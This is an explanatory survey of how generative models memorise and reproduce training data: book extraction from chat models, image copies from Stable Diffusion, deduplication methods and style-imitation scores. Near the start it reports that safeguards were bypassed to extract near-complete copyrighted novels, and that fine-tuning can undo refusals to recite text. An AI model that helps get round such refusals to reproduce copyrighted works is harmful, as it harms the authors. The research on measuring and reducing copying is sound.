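If a model returns 60 words of a novel correctly, changes one word, and then returns another 45 correctly, the software joins the two runs and counts 105 words. If 30 rewritten words separate two correct runs of 60, the software counts nothing, because neither run reaches the 100-word minimum. It also misses passages returned out of order. These rules undercount copying, but they make it very unlikely that a chance match or a stock phrase will raise the score.

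The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* ranged from a few pages to almost the whole book.

| Model | nv-recall | Longest matching passage | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

These figures mostly come from Ahmed and colleagues' best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they cannot be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent, or about 3,200 words, measures only what was extracted before then.

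The choice of books also matters. Ahmed and colleagues tested 13, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, and most runs still scored 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned at least 94 per cent of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two that are out of copyright in the United States, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan. As expected, they also failed on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

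Grok 3's nv-recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3 per cent, but that was about 3,700 words. Much of the remaining output in these runs reused the book's plot, themes and character names in new sentences, which nv-recall does not count.

Claude's 95.8 per cent nv-recall and Llama 3.1 70B's 96.3 per cent coverage measure different things. Coverage counts a passage if the model would complete it once in a thousand tries, given the true text before it each time. In the hosted test, the model was given only the opening and then continued from its own output, including any mistakes. A given nv-recall is therefore stronger evidence than the same coverage that an ordinary person could obtain the book.

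Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and published them after a 90-day wait. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The figures don't directly measure extraction from models released since. Refusals are also an unreliable guide to what a model has memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning on other books can bring back text that a hosted model otherwise refuses to recite.

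### Images from the first versions of Stable Diffusion

The best-known count for images, now several years old, comes from Carlini and colleagues. They applied their generate-and-filter method to the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generating 175 million pictures. The model had reproduced 94 training images within their limit on pixel difference, and they identified another 13 near-copies by eye. That makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109.

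The 94 images are about one in 3,700 of those targeted, which were themselves only about 0.2 per cent of the 160 million in the training set. The researchers also tried the 10,000 images that least resembled the rest of the set and extracted none. They did not test the great majority of the training images, so about a hundred is a minimum for that model. The figure is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see a copy, since they do not usually prompt a model with the captions of the most repeated pictures on the web.

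Few of the copied images were by illustrators or painters. Photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject made up 58 per cent, products for sale 17 per cent, and logos and posters 14 per cent, which leaves at most 11 per cent for other art and graphics. About a third of the images carried a copyright notice that restricted their use.

The same researchers extracted 23 images from Google's Imagen, then an unreleased model, after trying only the 1,000 most duplicated. They concluded that it memorised considerably more than Stable Diffusion. The two extraction rates are hard to compare, because the Stable Diffusion test covered the 350,000 most duplicated images, and the top 1,000 should be easier to extract. Their test on unusual images is better evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced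 none of 10,000. Imagen had more than twice as many weights and trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, 2022) had earlier looked for copies without selecting images that were repeated in the training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each of 9,000 captions, chosen at random from a set of 12 million training images that an automatic filter had rated as attractive. About 170 of the pictures (1.88 per cent) had an SSCD score above 0.5 against some image in that set.

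This is about 70 times the rate that Carlini and colleagues found, even though the captions were random. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. A picture that reuses one object or a background can reach an SSCD score of 0.5, but the pixel test would usually miss it. For example, prompts containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" reproduced a particular sofa from the training data about 20 per cent of the time. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption the researchers had used, so the copying came from other training images. Somepalli and colleagues also searched less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, so they probably missed copies of images elsewhere in it.

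*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) introduced a faster method that made it possible to check other models. Webster noticed that a memorised caption often produces a recognisable copy after a single denoising step, when an ordinary caption still gives a blur. He used Stable Diffusion 1 to screen the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in this way, then tried the most promising prompts on other models. The table separates exact copies of the caption's own image, exact copies of another training image, and template copies, which match a training image except in one region, such as a carpet that changes colour in a furniture advertisement.

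| Model | Exact copy of the caption's image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 15 | 32 |

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1, and they inherited its tendency to copy training images. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF removed duplicates before training, and those models returned far fewer exact copies. The paper's text reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, although its table lists four.

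The counts cannot be compared as rates, because Webster tried different numbers of prompts on different models. Webster entered about 100 prompts by hand into Midjourney, a commercial service, and chose them all because they had worked on Stable Diffusion 1. Midjourney had not disclosed its training data, so the 15 copies are mainly evidence that it trained on some of the same images.

### Newer image models

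Webster's work also produced a list of 500 prompts that later researchers have used as a standard test. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, ran these prompts on three generations of Stable Diffusion. The average SSCD score against the original training images was 0.524 for version 1.4 and 0.333 for version 2.0. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of network, only 39 of the 500 prompts produced a score above 0.3.

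Even those 39 may include few real copies. A score of 0.3 is well below the usual cut-off of 0.5 for a template copy, and the 39 averaged only 0.337. If each scored at least 0.3, no more than 7 can have reached 0.5, so copying has almost disappeared for these prompts.

The result does not show that Stable Diffusion 3 memorises less overall. As Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers found the prompts by attacking the first version, so the list contains captions that version had memorised. A newer model with different training data may have memorised other images, which these prompts would not reveal. A fair comparison would need a search of the newer model's own training captions, like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on the first version.

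Recent work still concentrates on the older versions of Stable Diffusion. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested a way to suppress copying with Webster's 500 prompts on version 1.4 and 219 prompts on version 2.0.

### Music

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers of music models measure memorisation, and names YuE, an open model that generates whole songs with vocals, as an exception among major releases. *YuE* (2025) describes a test in which the developers gave the model 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics for each test song, a setting they considered especially likely to produce copying. They then compared 1,200 generated songs with 1,200 songs from the training data, using a system built to recognise different versions of the same tune.

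The highest 1 per cent of the similarity scores were much lower than the scores between known cover versions, and moderate even compared with those between songs that only shared a genre. YuE's developers concluded that the model recombines musical patterns and does not memorise whole songs. The test supports that conclusion for whole songs, but it compares melodies across their full length and could miss a copied chorus or a few distinctive bars. It also gives no count of copied songs, so its results are not comparable with the figures for books or pictures.

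*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reports a more specific check of a music model that records which training recordings influenced each output. The researchers looked for copied instrument tracks that were missing from that record and found that these were rare. Their count is a minimum because they examined only tracks flagged by an automatic search and left out bass and drums. They also limit the finding to one model trained on one catalogue. The model accepts audio prompts but not text. For systems that do accept text, they cite earlier work that extracted training songs from deployed models using lyrics alone.

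## Near-duplicates and the effect of removing them

All the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were copies of the most repeated images in its training set. Deduplication, which removes repeats before training, is therefore an obvious way for developers to reduce copying. How well it works depends on what they count as a repeat, because a popular work usually circulates in altered versions as well as identical copies.

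### Exact, fuzzy and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is identical to another item in the training data. Exact duplicates arise when a hundred news sites publish the same agency file of a photographer's picture, or when fans paste the same poem into their blogs.

Near-duplicates, usually called fuzzy duplicates in research on text, are copies of a work that differ in small ways. A near-duplicate of an illustration might be a cropped thumbnail or a copy that a social network has recompressed. A near-duplicate of a novel might be the American edition with its own spelling, or a scan with some misread letters.

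A semantic duplicate has the same content in a different form, such as a French translation of the novel or a close retelling of one chapter. There is no natural boundary between fuzzy and semantic duplicates, so researchers choose one. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares computer programs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap between the pieces that make up two texts, and by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It counts two programs as textual near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.40, and as semantic duplicates if it is below 0.40 but their cosine similarity is at least 0.90.

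| Kind of duplicate | Example from a creator's work | Usual way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, whole item | One press photograph on 100 news sites | Matching file fingerprints |
| Exact, passage | A poem quoted on otherwise different pages | Shared strings of 50 tokens or more |
| Fuzzy, text | Two editions of a novel | MinHash |
| Fuzzy, image | A cropped or recompressed illustration | Perceptual hashes, copy-detector scores |
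| Semantic | A translation or a retelling | Embeddings |

### How developers find duplicates

Identical files are easy to find by comparing a short fingerprint of each file. Removing identical web pages still leaves passages that appear on many different pages. Developers find these with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows it, so repeated passages end up side by side. They then delete repeated strings of at least 50 tokens.

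For documents that are similar but not identical, developers usually estimate the Jaccard similarity. They cut each document into short overlapping runs of tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, then

J(A, B) = runs in both A and B / runs in either A or B.

Calculating J for every pair of documents in a web-sized collection would take far too long. MinHash estimates it by using a function to turn each run into a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number for each document. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability J, so the fraction of matches across 100 different functions is a good estimate of J that needs only 100 numbers per document.

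SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens, was made by removing documents from a larger collection when their similarity to another document, measured on 13-grams, exceeded 0.8. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) report in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that this step removed 49.6 per cent of the bytes in the original collection.

Small edits can get past this rule. A story of 1,000 tokens contains 988 runs of 13 tokens, and changing one token alters 13 of those runs. Ten well-spaced changes alter 130, so the two versions share 858 runs out of 1,118, a similarity of 0.77, and both stay in the data. The 50-token rule would catch this pair, because the long stretches between changes are identical. A change every 40 tokens would get past both rules.

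To remove near-duplicate images, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a perceptual hash, a fingerprint based on what a picture looks like instead of the exact contents of its file. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used SSCD, the copy-detector score. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The developers computed an SSCD embedding for each image, sorted the embeddings into 16,000 clusters, and searched for matches only within each cluster. For each image still in the set, they deleted every other image in its cluster that scored above a chosen threshold against it. Clustering reduces the computation needed, but two near-duplicates that fall into different clusters both remain in the set.

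Semantic deduplication works similarly with general-purpose embeddings, but the threshold matters more. Two photographers' pictures of the same bridge may have similar embeddings although neither is a copy, so a loose threshold would delete original work along with the duplicates.

The number of duplicates found in real data depends heavily on the search method. Webster reports that a search with CLIP embeddings marked almost a third of the two billion images in LAION-2B as near-duplicates. About 500 million of these were identical files, so comparing files alone would have missed very roughly 200 million others.

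### Why repetition leads to copying

Training adds up the loss over every item in the collection, so a work that appears n times counts n times:

total loss = Σ nᵢ × (loss on work i).

Memorising a poem that appears 100 times in the training data lowers the total training loss 100 times as much as memorising a similar poem that appears once, and takes up about the same space in the weights. When capacity is limited, the model is much more likely to memorise the repeated poem.

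Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character string appeared in the training data of several language models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. They then had the models write large amounts of text without a prompt and counted how often the same strings came out. On average, a string with 10 copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If the models had reproduced strings in proportion to their frequency in the training data, the ratio would have been 10.

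The output rate rises a thousandfold for a tenfold increase in copies, so it grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. If that held throughout, doubling the copies would multiply the rate by eight. But the models generated even heavily repeated strings much less often than they occurred in the training data, and they almost never generated strings with only one copy. Doubling the number of passes through the whole dataset roughly tripled the number of copies of training strings that the models generated, whether those strings were common or rare.

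Kandpal and colleagues leave open why the rise is so steep. Part of the reason may be that small gains in the probability of each token multiply over a whole passage.

### Captions and guidance in image models

In an image model, the caption matters as well as the number of copies. The model's first guess is the average of the training pictures that fit the caption. If one picture appears n times with that caption and m other pictures appear once each, the repeated picture makes up

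n / (n + m)

of the average. With five other pictures, one copy contributes a sixth and 95 copies contribute 95 per cent, which leaves hardly any blur.

Repetition ties an image to a caption only if the copies share that caption. A photograph that appears 100 times under 100 different captions has no single caption that points only to it. Webster found that repeats of the images Stable Diffusion copied exactly shared a caption much more often than repeats of other heavily repeated images. This helps to explain why the model does not reproduce most heavily repeated images. Kim and No also cite Somepalli and colleagues, who had earlier identified very specific captions as a major cause of memorisation and proposed training on several captions per image.

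Short captions add to memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because a repeated end marker fills the unused places in the prompt. Kim and No found that every previously reported memorised prompt was shorter than 40 tokens.

Guidance then strengthens the effect of the caption. If μ is the average of all the training pictures, x* the memorised one and g the guidance setting, Kim and colleagues show that the first guided guess is close to

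μ + g(x* − μ).

A common value of g is 7.5. Suppose a number in the compressed image is 0.4 in the average picture and 0.5 in the memorised one. The guided guess is 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.15, well past the memorised value. The software mixes only part of this guess into the noisy picture, but that is enough to pull the picture strongly towards x* from the start.

The pull also affects the prediction that the model makes without the prompt. That prediction starts out near the average of all the training pictures, but it uses the same noisy picture as input, and the noisy picture increasingly resembles x*. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the weight that either prediction gives to x* is

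p·e^λ / (p·e^λ + 1 − p),

where p is the share of x* among the candidate pictures before the model looks at the noisy one, and e^λ is how many times better the noisy picture fits x* than it fits the other candidates on average.

The formula also shows that repetition affects the prediction made without a prompt. For an image with 1,000 copies in a training set of 160 million, p without a prompt is 1 in 160,000, so the noisy picture must fit that image about 160,000 times better than the rest before this prediction gives it a weight of one half. For an image with a single copy, the noisy picture must fit about 160 million times better.

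By the last step, the two predictions have to agree closely for the output to be a copy, because

output − x* = (prediction with prompt − x*) + (g − 1) × (prediction with prompt − prediction without).

At a setting of 7.5, any remaining disagreement between them is multiplied by 6.5.

Kim and colleagues tested this account on 446 of Webster's prompts, making 20 pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 135 prompts, at least one picture had an SSCD score above 0.7 against the training image. With these prompts, the prediction typically moved sharply closer to the training image in the first few of the 50 steps and stayed close. With the other 311, it typically drifted further away. The experiment supports their explanation of how a low training loss leads to a copy, but it did not vary the number of copies in the training data, so it does not show how much repetition is needed to lower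 the loss that far.

### Removing duplicates from text

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the repeats. They compared two language models of 1.5 billion weights, one trained on C4, a 750-gigabyte collection of web text, and the other on the same collection without repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. Each model wrote a million samples of 256 tokens. The first reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. They note that removing repeats has little or no downside, since earlier work had found that it does not make language models worse at predicting text.

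This was a mild test of copying because the models wrote freely, whereas a user who supplies the start of a passage is more likely to get the rest. The count also left out near-verbatim copies.

Removing repeats also makes copies harder to recognise. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for detecting whether a generated passage came from the training data. They measured each by its AUC, the chance that a random training passage scores higher than a random new one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deduplication lowered the AUC of two scores, from 0.86 to 0.68 and from 0.76 to 0.67, but barely changed that of the third, which compares the model with a second language model.

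For strings that appeared only once in the training data, all three scores were close to guessing, and they improved as the number of copies rose. This looks like the opposite of the result for images because the image test checked whether a model had trained on one particular copy, while the text test checked whether the passage was in the data at all.

### Removing duplicates from images

For images, the most obvious evidence that deduplication reduces copying is the steep fall in exact copies that Webster found between version 1 of Stable Diffusion and the deduplicated version 2. Kim and No argue that the fall is mainly due to the new text encoder in version 2.1, which does not repeat the end marker, rather than to deduplication.

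They support this with a test on version 1.4. When they filled the unused places with exclamation marks, without retraining the model, the average SSCD score between the new pictures and the original copies fell to 0.14. This shows that the repeated marker helps trigger copies in version 1.4. It does not show what deduplication alone would have achieved, because version 2.1 changed both at once.

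Esser and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of removing near-duplicates from that of the text encoder. They compared two models that both had the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the text encoder cannot explain a difference between them. The baseline was trained on data with exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with near-duplicates removed as well, using an SSCD threshold of 0.5.

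They generated pictures from the captions of the most duplicated images and filtered them using Carlini and colleagues' method. The model trained without near-duplicates produced a fifth as many potentially memorised examples as the baseline.

This is good evidence that near-duplicates cause copying even after a developer has removed exact duplicates. The fivefold fall is in addition to any reduction from removing the exact ones. The result is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion 3, the model that the paper introduces, because the researchers trained small models for this test. The pictures are only "potentially" memorised because the test flags those that closely resemble one another, which usually but not always means that they match a training image.

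Some copies survive the removal of duplicates because only part of the picture is repeated. In Webster's test, Stable Diffusion 2 still returned nearly half as many template copies as version 1. Many came from online shops that show the same room with different carpets. Each version of the picture may appear only a few times, so a search for duplicates finds little repetition, even though the room appears in all of them. An illustrator whose drawing is sold on T-shirts in 40 colours could have the same problem. Webster suggests that a looser definition of a duplicate may be necessary to remove such images.

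### Fuzzy duplicates in text

Writers might want a model to memorise fuzzy duplicates so that they can detect whether it trained on their work. Researchers have proposed copyright traps, made-up passages that a writer hides many times in a web page. If a model later assigns these passages unusually high probability, it probably trained on the page. Deduplication would remove identical traps, so *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested traps whose copies differ slightly.

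Researchers made 100 trap passages, each 100 tokens long, and inserted 10 copies of each into public-domain books. One copy was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights on the books and measured how well they could tell the original traps from similar passages the model had never seen.

| Copies of each trap in the training data | AUC |
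|---|---|
| 10 identical copies | 0.90 |
| Original and 9 copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Original and 9 copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| Original only | 0.59 |

Changing 4 tokens in 100 hardly reduced the effect of the extra copies. If one token in each stretch of 25 is changed, no two copies share a run of 50 tokens, so the standard rule for removing repeated strings would leave them all in place.

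AUC is an awkward measure of how much a fuzzy copy counts, because the gain from each extra copy is not constant. In their 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues therefore asked how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC, and divided that by the number of fuzzy copies. A fuzzy copy with a value of 1 counts as much as an exact one, and a copy with a value of 0 does not count at all. These are their results for GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights:

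| Change made to a 100-token passage | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paper's main figure is that a fuzzy duplicate can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact one. This is the top of the range for passages with about 10 per cent of their tokens edited. The researchers found similar results in three other models when they replaced tokens.

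Paraphrases contributed much less to memorisation, and their effect rose with the number of short phrases they shared with the original. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements spoiled the meaning. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models mostly memorise shared wording rather than shared meaning. The university's press release, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), misleadingly describes "partially modified or reworded" text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies.

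To see how common fuzzy duplicates are, they examined SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. It still contained more than 700,000 sequences that appeared at least 1,000 times. They picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched a twentieth of the dataset for variants. From this they estimated that, across the whole dataset, each sequence had about 4,000 further copies that differed by 14 edits or fewer, and more than 20,000 that differed by 50 or fewer.

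The standard 50-token rule would remove many of these variants, but for each sequence it would leave an average of 2,500 that are within 20 edits of the sequence. Each of those has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy. If their effects add up, the 2,500 variants would have as much effect as at least 750 exact copies, but the experiments with 10 copies cannot confirm that the effects add up at this scale.

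Much of this repetition is boilerplate, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that follow one template, so the figures do not describe a typical novel. They are more relevant to a famous passage that people quote with small mistakes on thousands of pages. A work that appears online in one edition, on one site, probably does not have thousands of variants.

The experiments also measure how detectable a passage is, not whether a user could extract it from the model. In a smaller check of approximate extraction, Shilov and colleagues found that fuzzy copies contributed in a similar way. The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this finding, because many sequences remained memorised after only exact copies were removed.

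Stricter deduplication would catch more of these variants. But deleting shared strings of 20 tokens instead of 50 would also remove useful text and leave gaps in the middle of documents, and comparing passages by edit distance would take a lot of compute on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Semantic duplicates and larger models

Shilov and colleagues worked mostly with small models of 1 to 3 billion weights, and say that meaning may play a larger part in bigger ones. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues reported evidence for something like this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (March 2026). They took 1,000 educational web texts and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For every version, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's weights. If two texts have similar gradients, training on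 one has much the same effect as training on the other.

In small models, the direction in which a text pushed the weights depended mostly on surface features such as the language or capital letters, so the directions for a text and its translation could be no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. The directions for a text and its translation were increasingly similar in more capable models. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

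Kazdan and colleagues describe the consequence as a shrinking dataset. If n documents are spread evenly over K different meanings, and s is the average similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, the documents are worth about

n / (1 + s(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. With 1,000 documents and 100 meanings, a model for which s is zero learns from all 1,000. At s = 0.1, they are worth about 500, and at s = 1, about 91. The same collection therefore becomes more repetitive as the model improves.

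Near-duplicates are a bigger problem in larger datasets. Researchers embedded about 190 million documents from a collection that had already been deduplicated. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, each document's nearest neighbour was much closer than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a collection of AI-written text, the same change appeared at about a tenth of that sample size.

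Kazdan and colleagues studied how efficiently models learn, not how much they copy. They could not train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so their training experiments used exact repeats instead, in models with at most 344 million weights. Two texts can also produce similar gradients without teaching a model the same words. A French translation of an English novel cannot directly teach a model the order of the English words, although it can reinforce the characters, the events and their sequence.

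The two findings are therefore compatible. A model's recall of a text's wording may depend mainly on copies that share the wording, as Shilov and colleagues found, while translations and retellings may strengthen a large model's knowledge of the story. If so, deleting every English copy of a novel from the training data could prevent a model from reciting the novel but leave it able to retell the story in detail.

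## Copying a style as distinct from copying a work

Style imitation is new output that people recognise as a particular creator's style but that reproduces none of the creator's works, such as a picture of a modern airport in Van Gogh's thick, swirling brushstrokes. Removing duplicates of a picture from the training data can stop a model from reproducing that picture, but the model can still learn the artist's style from their other pictures.

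Researchers define style differently. *DiffSim* (2024), a paper introducing a measure of visual similarity, describes style as a set of global characteristics such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), a study of AI pastiches of contemporary art, also includes an artist's themes. It gives the example of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, whose look ChatGPT users applied to their own photographs. Both definitions include composition, which a template copy also takes from a single picture, so there is no sharp line between imitating a style and copying a work.

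### Measuring style

Copy detectors such as SSCD are designed to find copies of the same picture, so they are little help in comparing the styles of two different scenes by the same painter. Researchers therefore use embeddings that place pictures with similar styles close together. The most widely used is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024). They trained it on about half a million LAION images tagged by artist, medium and movement, pulling together the embeddings of pictures that share tags and pushing the others apart.

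To score a generated picture g, a researcher collects n reference works by the artist, a₁ to aₙ, and averages the cosine similarities:

style score = (1/n) × Σ cos(g, aᵢ)

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues scored generated pictures for 96 artists in a similar way, using the average embedding of each artist's works. They suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present.

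Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) checked CSD scores against an art expert's ratings in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, the published version of their study of Van Gogh and other artists. The expert rated five generated pictures for each of 20 artists on a scale of 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.91, where 1 means that both put the artists in the same order. That is strong agreement, but it comes from one person, whereas the researchers used 15 people for a parallel test on faces.

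The score also depends on the prompt. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that more complex prompts produced pictures further from the artist's real style. By the same measure, pictures from PixArt were further from the artists' styles than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL. Verma and colleagues used short prompts such as "A painting in the style of X", so their scores are probably close to the highest that ordinary users would get.

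### What a style score cannot show

A high score is evidence of one artist's style only if other artists' works would score lower. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists, using a measure called the discrimination gap:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to any other artist's works

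A negative gap means that at least one other artist's works are typically closer to the artist's works than those works are to one another. Frochte found a negative gap for 20 of the 89 artists. These are four of them:

| Artist | Similarity among own works | Closest other artist | Similarity to that artist's works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | 0.449 | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0.534 |
| Gustave Doré | 0.263 | Francisco Goya | 0.330 |
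| Isaac Levitan | 0.289 | Ivan Shishkin | 0.319 |
| Frederic Leighton | 0.293 | John William Godward | 0.313 |

The same score can also mean different things for different artists. A picture that scores 0.3 against Doré's works is more similar to them than they typically are to one another, but 0.3 would be a low score against Kyōsai's works.

The problem also occurs with generated pictures. Frochte used four image generators to make pictures in the styles of eight artists. The intended artist had the highest score for 88 of 95 pictures in the styles of the four artists with a positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 in the styles of the four with a negative gap. Fine-tuning a generator on the artists' works did not solve the problem, because at least 85 per cent of the pictures meant to imitate an artist with a negative gap were still closer to a rival's works.

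The individual pairs in the table are less certain than the overall rate. With 10 to 27 works per artist, the gap was clearly below zero for only three of the 20. The rate also depends on how many artists are in the comparison, because adding an artist can turn a positive gap negative but never the reverse. In a larger collection of 1,639 artists, the rate was 39.4 per cent.

Subtracting each picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbours corrects the error caused by pictures that sit close to almost everything in the embedding. Choosing an artist's reference works in more than one technique, rather than only woodcuts for example, also helps. Neither correction separates artists who worked in the same tradition, and Frochte found that such artists overlapped in all four embeddings tested. In those cases, the score may correctly reflect that the pictures look alike, but it cannot be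 used to tell whose style a model has imitated.

A high score also does not show where a model learned the style, because a base model may come close to an artist's style before anyone fine-tunes it on a particular artwork. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) therefore generates 20 pictures from the same prompts with the base model as well as the fine-tuned one, and rescales the scores so that one cut-off can apply to all artworks.

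### How many pictures it takes

Verma and colleagues asked how many of an artist's pictures a model must train on before it can imitate that artist. They call this number the imitation threshold:

threshold for an artist = the smallest k for which a model trained on k of the artist's pictures produces a recognisable imitation

How many of an artist's pictures a model needs to imitate their style is a causal question, because it concerns what would happen if the training data held more or fewer pictures by the same artist. The direct way to answer it is to train models on datasets that differ only in the number of that artist's pictures. A researcher who halved the range at each step could search up to 100,000 pictures with about 16 models. At an estimated $600,000 for one training run of Stable Diffusion, that would cost about $10 million for a single artist.

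They instead compared different artists within existing models, using 400 classical and 400 modern artists from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. The "classical" group runs from the Baroque to Cubism, and the "modern" group includes Post-Impressionism, Surrealism and Pop Art. Because the list comes from an encyclopedia, it may not represent illustrators who publish mainly on social media.

To count each artist's training pictures, the study took images whose captions named the artist, then removed those that were not art and those that did not resemble the artist's works on WikiArt. The resemblance filter used CSD, a model that compares styles, and told artists apart with about 95 per cent accuracy. The study then generated 1,000 pictures per artist from five prompts and measured their similarity to the ten closest training pictures. Similarity was about 0.2 for artists with almost no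 training pictures, and the highest score was 0.76.

Finally, they sorted the artists by number of training pictures and used a change-detection algorithm to find where the average score jumped. They repeated this on 1,000 random subsets of the artists and reported the mean. The table compares these results with those in the 2024 version of the study.

| Model | Classical, 2025 | Modern, 2025 | Classical, 2024 | Modern, 2024 |
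|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 304 | 208 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 302 | 212 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 330 | 292 | 185 | 241 |
| Earlier latent diffusion model | 416 | 412 | not tested | not tested |

The estimates for classical artists rose sharply between the two versions, which suggests that the threshold is not exact. In 2024, Verma and colleagues found two jumps for these artists in version 1.1, at 112 and 391 pictures, and reported the lower one. The published figure of 304 lies between them and varied by about 56 between subsets of artists.

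They attribute the higher thresholds in version 2.1 to its different text encoder. In a test on politicians' faces, the threshold was between 234 and 252 for all five releases of version 1, which share an encoder, and 369 for version 2.1. They suggest that the earlier model needed more pictures because its training set was smaller, but they did not test this.

The art expert's ratings agreed with the threshold for 19 of the 20 artists (95 per cent). This supports the idea that imitation becomes recognisable somewhere in this range, but 20 artists are too few to determine the exact threshold. The 2024 version also reported 95 per cent agreement, with a classical threshold of 112.

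Some artists scored far higher than their picture counts predicted, usually because captions used another name. The French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". Wilhelm von Kaulbach had 81 under his full name and 978 under "Von Kaulbach". A living artist estimating their own exposure would therefore need to count pictures under their legal name, signature and online handles. Other cases had many pictures but a low score. For celebrities, group photographs explain about a fifth of these cases, but the researchers found no single cause for the rest.

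All four models date from 2022 or earlier, so the study does not cover newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The only model added in the published version is older than the other three. The method needs public training data, which is not available for many newer models. Verma and colleagues say they cannot predict how the threshold would change with a larger model or dataset.

### The three assumptions

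Comparing different artists answers the causal question only if three assumptions hold. The most important is that artists are interchangeable, meaning that the model's imitation of an artist with 300 pictures shows how well it would imitate another if it had trained on 300 of theirs. To test this, Verma and colleagues compared artists whose picture counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in score was −0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones. Positive and negative differences cancel out in these averages, so they could be near zero even if individual artists differed a great deal. The researchers also plotted the spread of the differences and judged it small.

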